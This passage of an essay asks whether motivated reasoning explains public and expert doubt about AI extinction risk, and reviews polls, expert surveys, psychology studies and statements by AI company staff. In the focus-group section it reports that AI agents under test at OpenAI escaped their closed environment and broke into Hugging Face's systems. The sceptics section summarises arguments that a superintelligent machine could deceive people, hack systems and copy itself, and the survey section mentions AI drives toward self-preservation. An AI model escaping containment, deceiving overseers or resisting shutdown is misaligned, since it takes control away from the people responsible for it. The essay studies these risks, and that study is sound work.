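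When a scientific finding really does conflict with a belief, people can resolve the conflict by changing that belief. Some Christian biology students have done this by reading the Bible as allegory, and *Reframing biblical interpretation helps religious students accept evolution* (Dolan, 2025) describes a teaching approach based on changing how students interpret scripture. This is more candid than denying the conflict, but it requires more of the student, and some parents would object to a biology instructor teaching students how to read Genesis.

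Self-affirmation largely avoids the problem because it involves no claim about what the finding implies. After writing about friendship, the man who eats beef still has to decide whether to keep eating it, but he may be more willing to look at the evidence on cattle first.

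## Whether it explains public resistance to claims of serious AI risk

A generation after Bryan complained that Darwin had robbed humans of their dignity, the British mathematician Alan Turing suspected that people resisted the idea of thinking machines for a similar reason. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to several objections to the idea, including one he called "Heads in the Sand". The objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so we should "hope and believe that they cannot do so".

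Turing thought that people seldom state this objection so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject at all. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be *necessary*, since nothing could then take their place. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more highly than others do. He didn't try to refute the objection, but said that consolation would be more appropriate and that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

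Turing had no evidence for this diagnosis, and a few pages later he explained similar doubts quite differently. People had told him that a machine would never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly and could each do only one narrow job. He considered this a poor inference from too small a sample, like that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English. People can make this mistake without wanting machines to be limited.

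### Three claims in one warning

Warnings about AI usually claim that AI can match human abilities, that it will do so soon, and that it will then be dangerous. The danger here is *AI existential risk*, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

Only the claim that AI can match humans plainly threatens human uniqueness. The claim that AI is dangerous is unwelcome because it means that people and their children could die early, and that everything they hoped would outlast them could be lost. Terror management theory therefore predicts that people will resist this second claim, while Kahan's theory predicts that they will resist it only if their group has taken a side.

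Suppose a woman is 90% sure that AI can match humans. She thinks that, if it can, there is a 50% chance it will do so within twenty years, and that this would then lead to catastrophe 20% of the time. Her estimate of a catastrophe from AI that arrives in that period is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 90% chance of becoming as clever as she is within twenty years, and a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by doing so. If she hates the thought of such a machine, and this lowers her 90% to 30%, her 9% falls to 3%. Her brother might also say 3% because he thinks AI has only a one in six chance of becoming that clever in twenty years. Their neighbour might say it because he thinks such machines would cause a catastrophe only one time in fifteen. A poll that asks only about the catastrophe would get the same answer from all three, though only the woman is protecting a belief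 in human uniqueness.

The claim that AI is dangerous also differs from the claim that humans share ancestors with apes, because it is a forecast and experts disagree about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% and the mean was 16%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% agrees with the median researcher, so we can't call her doubt a rejection of science. Her doubt might still be motivated, but we can't show this by comparing her view with an expert consensus, because there isn't one.

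### How much resistance there is

Most Americans have concerns about AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about its growing use in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 17% expect AI to affect the country positively over the next decade and 42% expect it to do harm. Almost two-thirds think the government has done too little to regulate it.

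Those questions measure general worry, which may have nothing to do with extinction. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey of Americans' fears in which AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

Questions about survival get more varied answers. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 45% were not. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's question didn't single out AI, and a lot of alarming news appeared between the two polls. Neither poll measured how likely people think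 extinction is, and a person can be very concerned about a 2% chance of it.

In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First came closer to asking about likelihood. It questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to a second-hand report on a Russian news site, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. So about 22% doubted the risk, and 63% thought it at least moderate. Concern may have been unusually high, because current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news that week warning that AI could kill everyone.

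The polls limit how much the motive account can explain. If people usually refused to believe bleak things about humanity's future, a majority would not say that AI might well destroy humanity. The account could still explain why some people doubt the risk, or why nearly everyone's estimate is a little lower than it would otherwise be. Party loyalty doesn't seem to explain much of the doubt either. When Public First grouped people by their 2024 vote, 61% of those on the right and 72% of those on the left saw at least a moderate risk, and the two sides were equally likely to think destruction almost certain.

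There is less polling on whether people expect powerful AI *soon*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that many people had underestimated its pace, but they could have done so without hoping it would be slow.

### Four explanations for the doubt

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, gives the motive account in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It argues that people want to believe humans are special and don't like to think about death. In its view, when people hear that scientists are worried, they prefer to think that the scientists belong to a cult or that companies are exaggerating to raise money, mainly because these explanations are comforting.

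PauseAI assumes that AI is dangerous and asks why people don't see it. Some of the reasons it lists are good grounds for doubt. For example, many people have predicted the end of the world, and all of them have been wrong so far. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, but a person who relies on it isn't necessarily seeking comfort.

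People may also resist these claims for reasons other than wanting the risk to be unreal. They may be unfamiliar with the arguments, associate the warnings with films, or distrust the companies that issue many of them. Distrust would lead them to give the warnings less weight, as it did for Joan. Giving the warnings somewhat less weight seems fair when they come from the head of an AI company, because saying that his product could end the world also implies that it is powerful.

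| Explanation | Who should doubt most | What should reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to meaning | People whose sense of worth depends on human superiority or survival | Making the prospect easier to bear, without new evidence |
| Unfamiliarity | People who have heard few of the arguments | Explanation and examples |
| Science fiction | People who think the idea comes from films | Showing how the risk could arise outside a film |
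| Distrust of companies | People who think the industry gains from the warnings | Evidence that doesn't rest on the companies' word |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person. For example, someone who has never heard the arguments may also dislike their conclusion.

### The reasons people give

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the views of people who rejected it. An earlier survey by the same research group found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the new study, the group recruited 1,101 Americans online, asked them to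 explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

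Few people attacked the claim that AI can match humans, which is the one that threatens human uniqueness. The 5% who called AI incapable of such harm came closest, typically saying that it could not be sentient or have emotions. Many more questioned when dangerous AI would arrive. One person felt it was a long way off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. Turing described a similar inference, in which people judge what machines could do from the machines they have seen.

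The most common reason for disagreeing was that AI is not as bad as nuclear war. This doesn't really deny the risk, since the person who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad" could still think AI is quite bad. The statement prompted this comparison by mentioning nuclear war, and some of these people might have agreed with a version that didn't.

Several people were more worried about the climate than about AI, and one thought environmental change would make humans extinct long before AI could. She was not protecting a belief that humanity will survive, so the wish to avoid bleak conclusions is a poor explanation for her doubts about AI.

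People hardly mentioned films either, although films may have shaped how they picture AI without their noticing. Rethink Priorities points out that the explanations people gave may be rationalisations, which is what Hornsey and Fielding would expect from anyone defending a deeper attitude. The answers therefore can't rule out a hidden motive, but they do show that many people disagreed with a particular sentence for ordinary reasons and misunderstood AI in ordinary ways. Some thought, for instance, that a program can only do what its programmers tell it to.

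### Staying special without denying anything

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, studied the threat to uniqueness more directly. They had noticed that people discussing advances in AI sounded defensive and kept returning to what it couldn't yet do. Monin said people dismissed each success as only mimicry and pattern matching. Turing had met the same response when he described how a machine might do something supposedly beyond it. People tended to find the method "really rather base".

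Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes experiments by Santoro and Monin. They listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour and being moral. About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each listed attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

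The researchers had also expected the readers to downgrade logic and the other shared attributes, which would have looked more like sour grapes, but this didn't happen. The readers seem to have accepted what AI could do and placed more value on the attributes it lacked. If so, they could still see humans as special without denying AI's abilities. Someone who thinks that love and humour make us human has less reason to resist evidence that a machine can reason better than she can.

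The result can also be explained without any threat. An article about AI draws attention to the differences between humans and machines, so a reader may take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart". An article about trees doesn't separate logic from humour in this way, because trees have neither. Santoro and Monin didn't ask whether people believed that AI would surpass humans or endanger them. They also acknowledge, in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the studies took place in the months before ChatGPT made such systems familiar.

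Anthropocentric beliefs, which put humans at the centre, also predict how people judge what AI makes. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people liked the same artwork less, and found it less creative, when its label said that AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Their lower ratings could be a defence of human uniqueness, but they could also follow directly from the belief. Anyone who thinks only humans can be creative must think that an AI's picture involved no creativity, and would give it a low rating even if they wanted to be wrong.

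### Misreading a table about AI

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. Participants read small tables of made-up results and said which of two procedures had done better, a question with a right answer. In one table, about applications for parking permits, 348 of one office's applicants were satisfied and 98 were not, while the other office had 202 who were satisfied and 41 who were not. The second office did better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, even though the first had more satisfied applicants.

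Some participants saw the two rows labelled as two towns. Others saw them labelled as human clerks and AI, and half of these participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. People's attitudes to AI made no difference to how well they read the table about towns. With the clerks and AI labels, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who read about towns, while those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Similar tables about self-driving cars and about predicting which prisoners would reoffend gave broadly similar results, although for prisoners attitudes only made people less accurate. Whether people wanted the government to regulate AI more strictly mattered much less.

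People's feelings about AI can lead them to misread evidence about it, whether they like AI or dislike it. People who like AI might therefore discount warnings about extinction. But the tables didn't concern human uniqueness or survival. The attitude questionnaire also mixed wishes with beliefs, such as whether AI makes many errors. In the parking study, people chose correctly only 52% of the time on average, barely better than chance, so many were probably guessing. Someone who has to guess can reasonably pick the procedure they already think is better.

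### What changes people's minds

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious names no client or sponsor in its summary, but it was clearly looking for messages that would win support for regulation.

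In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed to them like an implausible scare story.

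The story made the risk more vivid and softened people's resistance. It might have hardened their resistance if they mainly resisted the risk because it is dreadful. Unfamiliarity and distrust of companies both explain the softening easily, since the story was new to most listeners and they didn't have to take an executive's word for the danger. Kunda's account can explain it too, since the incident made doubts about the danger harder to justify.

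The story also prompted people to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, which is not surprising because the new script had itself brought up Hollywood. These references accompanied greater belief, so the link with science fiction evidently did not stop these listeners from taking the risk seriously.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised large gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe much of it, even though it gave anyone who wanted to stop worrying a reason to do so. A better-written script might have been more persuasive.

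The focus groups had no control group, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising. We therefore can't tell how much of the change in participants' responses came from the incident. Participants in the first round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for regulation is a bad measure of belief in the risk.

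Kestin and Soares measured belief in AI risk directly, before and after a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both times. It asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded.

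The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was only one step up among the seven ranges people could choose from. The average rose by 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one, and the rest didn't change theirs. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs.

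If unfamiliarity explains the resistance, newcomers should have started with lower estimates and moved most. They did move most, but they started with estimates similar to everyone else's. This may only reflect who came, since a newcomer who thinks the idea is silly is unlikely to spend an evening on it. People who avoid the subject because they can't bear it would have stayed away too, so we can learn very little about them from the event. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and also that attendees may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk. Another limitation is that one of the two researchers was measuring his own ability to persuade.

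Their comparison with other surveys is relevant to Turing's hunch about intellectual people. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, but in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. We might expect such a gap if clever people have more to lose from clever machines. However, 93% of the audience at the Harvard event agreed before it began, and many of them presumably value thinking too. The undergraduates may have had better-informed doubts, or more interest in other causes.

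People can also be familiar with AI without being familiar with the arguments about its risks. In the Chapman survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. Marketplace's correspondent couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or whether optimists use it more. Heavy users may also want their habit to be harmless but, like Kunda's coffee drinkers, they have some honest reasons to think it is.

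### An experiment that could settle more

None of these studies varied a threat to meaning and then measured belief in AI risk. Myers and Everett (2026) came closest in pilot studies for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which examined whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral. In one pilot, 331 British adults read either that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, or that experts thought it could never become smart in the way humans are.

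People who read about superior machines neither rejected the idea nor played down the danger, as they might have if the prospect made them defensive. On seven-point scales, they expected AI to be much more intelligent than the other group did (6.13 against 4.21) and rated it more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). In a second pilot, 374 people read that a fictional system called OmegaAI had either succeeded or failed at designing a vaccine. Participants rated the successful version slightly less dangerous (4.07 against 4.39), though the evidence for that difference was weak.

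Both pilots changed people's reasons for belief as well as how threatened they might feel. A machine that can outwit everyone is more dangerous than one that can't, and a machine that designs vaccines looks helpful. In both pilots, people also expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral. Many researchers who worry about AI think this is a mistake, because a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. But this mistake would make someone doubt the danger even if they had no wish for comfort.

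A better test would vary how much a threat hurts while keeping the evidence the same. Experimenters could randomly assign people to read one of two short essays about what makes human life worthwhile. One would argue that our worth lies in being the best thinkers on Earth, and the other that it lies in caring for one another. Neither would mention AI or what machines can do. Everyone would then read the same account of recent advances in AI and arguments about its dangers.

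Neither essay gives evidence about what machines can do, so readers with no motive to reject the risk should give the same estimates after either one. If the threat to uniqueness matters, people who have just read that our worth lies in thinking should give a lower probability that AI can match humans. The experimenters should ask about this separately from when it might happen, and ask how dangerous AI would be *if* it did match humans. A threat to uniqueness gives people no obvious reason to change that last answer. In the earlier example, if the woman lowered her probability that AI can match humans from 90% to 60%, her overall estimate would fall from 9% to 6%, even if her estimate of how dangerous such machines would be stayed at 20%.

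Half of each group should instead read about an equally bleak risk unrelated to human superiority, such as an engineered pandemic. If the essay about thinking lowers belief in that risk just as much, it has probably made people gloomy or inattentive. The experimenters would also need to measure participants' prior beliefs, wishes and trust in AI companies, as the checklist requires.

The study would need about 540 people per essay to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, the average that Epton and colleagues found for self-affirmation on health messages. Showing that the effect was 0.17 larger for AI than for the pandemic would take about 1,100 people in each of the four groups. Recruiting people who say they avoid news about AI would also be worthwhile, since they are the most likely to find the subject hard to bear and the least likely to attend a lecture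 on it.

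## Whether it explains expert resistance to claims of serious AI risk

Anyone who accepts that AI might cause human extinction has to live with a frightening thought. A researcher who has spent thirty years developing AI may also have to conclude that her life's work, which earned her the respect of her colleagues and gave her students their careers, could contribute to a catastrophe. If people doubt findings that imply they have done wrong, she has a stronger motive than almost anyone to doubt this one. She also has far more at stake than the people who could take $20 from a climate charity.

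An expert who wanted to doubt claims of serious AI risk would find it easy to justify her doubts. In Kunda's account, people can believe what they want only if they can make a case for it, and experts are good at making cases. Nobody has built a machine much cleverer than people, so no measurement can prove a researcher wrong if she decides that such a machine would be safe. Forecasts about superhuman AI also get almost no feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuitions in fields that are regular and give quick, clear feedback, such as chess and firefighting.

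Small biases could also add up. To form a view about AI, someone has to choose how to frame the question, decide what to read, judge the arguments, remember them later and decide which experts to trust. Some people who work on AI safety argue that bias at each stage feeds into the next, both in people who believe in the risk and in people who don't. Suppose two researchers would both put the risk at 10% if they were unbiased. One hopes it is low, which divides her odds by 1.2 at each of the five stages. The other has warned about AI for years and would like to be right, which multiplies his odds by 1.2 each time. Over five stages, each researcher's odds change by a factor of about 2.5, so she ends up at 4% and he ends up at 22%. Nobody has measured these factors in AI researchers, so the example shows only that small biases could produce a large disagreement.

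Salary and status could bias researchers too, but not always towards denial. An engineer can keep her job and salary without believing that her work is safe. A researcher's status depends on what her colleagues respect. A young academic may be embarrassed to bring up extinction in a department where people find the subject silly, but a researcher at a company whose chief executive discusses it in public may gain standing by taking it seriously.

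### How many researchers doubt the risk

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led all four, according to the group's *FAQ*. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

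The profession doesn't seem to be in denial, but some researchers do think the risk is tiny. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the bottom quarter of the December 2024 answers were at or below 1%. The odds at 25% are 33 times the odds at 1%. If two people had the same evidence and the same priors, a bias would have to double one person's odds at each of five stages to produce a gap that wide. Motives might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

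Many of the researchers may not have had a settled view to defend. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. For the question of when every *occupation* could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. The survey's organisers couldn't fully explain this 56-year gap, but it suggests that people were working out their answers as they went.

Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such surveys, warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. The survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used. This matters here because these researchers have the most to feel guilty about.

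Other surveys also find plenty of concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI and thought that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But the definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could support such a policy while thinking extinction unlikely.

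Even if AI researchers doubted the risk more than other people did, that would not show that guilt had changed their minds. Students who already believed that AI might kill everyone had a good reason to study something else, which could leave more doubters in the field.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at what experts believe. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field also took part in.

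The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as more like an agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The table gives the average answers of three groups on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field defined "AGI" as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

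| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
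| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

If guilt caused the doubt, people in industry should doubt most, because they build the products. They were the most inclined to call the risks overstated and to see AI as a tool. But they were less inclined than academics to think that people can always turn AI off or that safety work wastes time. The sample included fewer than twenty people from industry, so any of these differences between industry and academics could easily be due to chance.

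Overall, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest, which would not amount to denial.

Field also asked when people wanted someone to build AGI, the closest any of these surveys came to measuring a wish. People who wanted it soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn AI off (an average of 3.4), while people who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). The first group may have believed this because they wanted AGI, or they may have wanted AGI soon because they believed this, since anyone who thinks AI can always be turned off has less reason to delay it. The surveys of students' views on evolution also couldn't show whether the expectation or the disbelief came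 first.

Field puts more weight on unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also tend to pursue certain others, such as staying switched on, because they help it achieve the first. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of this or had heard only the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The pattern was clearer for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term well or fairly well thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

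Safety researchers alone could account for some of this correlation, since they chose the work because they were worried and learn the vocabulary on the job. Doubt can also cause unfamiliarity. A researcher who finds the topic silly will stop reading about it, and so will one who finds it painful. In the second case, the wish to avoid that pain would have kept her ignorant. People can also have an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation.

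Midway through the survey, Field randomly assigned each person to read either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article about AI. None of the readings had a significant effect on people's beliefs. Field suggests that people may have been defensive, but only 87 got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Some sceptics also gave reasons for being unmoved. One complained that a warning had extended a trend line far beyond the data.

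### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons people give in public. They used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

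About 40% of these clashes were about cause and effect and 26% about forecasts, while only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the risk is close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

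Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the guests argued as they did. Current evidence can't settle forecasts or causal claims, so we would expect honest people to disagree about them, but we would also expect wishes to have the most influence there. Someone swayed by a wish may give the same reasons as someone without one. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values, which counts against the suspicion that they argue in quite different ways.

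Two careful people can also reach very different estimates because they frame the problem differently. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith listed six steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and estimated the risk at about 5%. Nate Soares listed the conditions that must all hold for things to go *well*, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. If someone gives each item on a list of six a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is about 5%. The risk is then about 5% if the items are steps towards catastrophe, but about 95% if they are conditions for survival. What a person wants to be true may affect which list they find natural, but so may training or habit.

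The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies predictions, had already run an *adversarial collaboration*, published in 2024, in which people who were worried about AI and people who weren't spent months discussing their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues report that the two sides hardly converged, and that they too differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Most of the sceptics were skilled general forecasters, not AI researchers, so they had no life's work in AI to defend, and guilt about building AI can't explain their doubts.

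Since then, the institute has asked larger groups for forecasts that it can check within a few years. In a survey that began in April 2026, it asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2030 for AI experts, 2037 for the public, and 2028 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. These superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in the earlier project, but superforecasters as a group evidently don't refuse to believe in rapid progress.

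### People who build it and say it is dangerous

Many people at the leading AI companies openly accept that AI is dangerous, yet denial should be strongest there if building AI made people deny its dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements from the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

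Employees of AI companies have made similar statements. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). A safety researcher still at Anthropic put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

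Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he asked for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. His company has continued to build advanced AI.

People can therefore accept the danger and keep working on AI, as long as they can justify the work. They usually argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be people who take the risks seriously. This protects their moral standing at least as well as denial does, because they can see themselves as trying to prevent a disaster.

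Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI industry will cause a catastrophe. She believes that if her company stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead and the chance would rise to 21%. If she is right, her work makes the world safer. But if her company's departure would slow the whole industry and reduce the chance to 19%, her work makes the world more dangerous. No one can measure the difference between 19% and 21%, so a wish to think well of herself could easily sway her judgement about the effect of her company stopping, even if her estimate of 20% is honest. Researchers looking for motivated reasoning in AI companies should probably ask people what would happen if their company stopped, as well as how dangerous AI is.

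The justification may still be correct. If a company believed the justification, it would have good reason to ask for rules that slow everyone, much as Amodei did. But a leader who wanted credit for caution without falling behind might make the same request.

Coxon said that executives tone down their public statements about the danger of AI but express fear in private. If so, their public denial is strategic, since they privately believe in the risk. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race". If guilt about building AI always led to denial, it should have done so at both companies. However, people who were already worried may have been more likely to choose Anthropic.

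Employees who speak out are not a random sample, and those who stay silent may include many who avoid the subject. The statements show that some people can build AI while believing it might kill everyone, but others may find this too uncomfortable and stop believing it. People can also relieve the discomfort by leaving, as Coxon did. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He had more work to regret than almost anyone, although he was late enough in his career to have less to lose by speaking.

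### What the sceptics argue

Sceptics have published arguments, which we can judge without knowing what anyone hopes is true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three arguments common in the press.

One argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and treating some groups unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, but they find little evidence of such distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. In any case, the argument concerns what deserves attention, so someone can accept it and still put the risk of extinction at 10%. It is therefore a mistake to assume that everyone who makes the argument rejects the risk.

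Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should deal with those failings and not worry about machines taking over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that people may be unable to overcome them in time. They add that the argument becomes trivial if every accident counts as human failure.

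The third argument is that humanity would have many chances to prevent a disaster. For one to happen, people would have to build a superintelligent machine, give it resources, let it reach dangerous weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances offer little protection, because a superintelligent machine could deceive people, break into computer systems and copy itself. The chance to avoid building it offers more, but developers would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. When campaigners proposed a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

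A sceptic could reply that this part of their case depends on how they define superintelligence. If a machine is by definition better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and hacking, of course it will be hard to stop. Many sceptics doubt that anyone will build such a machine, or expect the change to be gradual enough for people to respond. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down. That is some reason to think warnings can affect decisions before it is too late, though he may not do it.

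Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more technical case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run the AI company Mechanize, and their essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." Few people better fit the hypothesis that accusation leads to doubt. They argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

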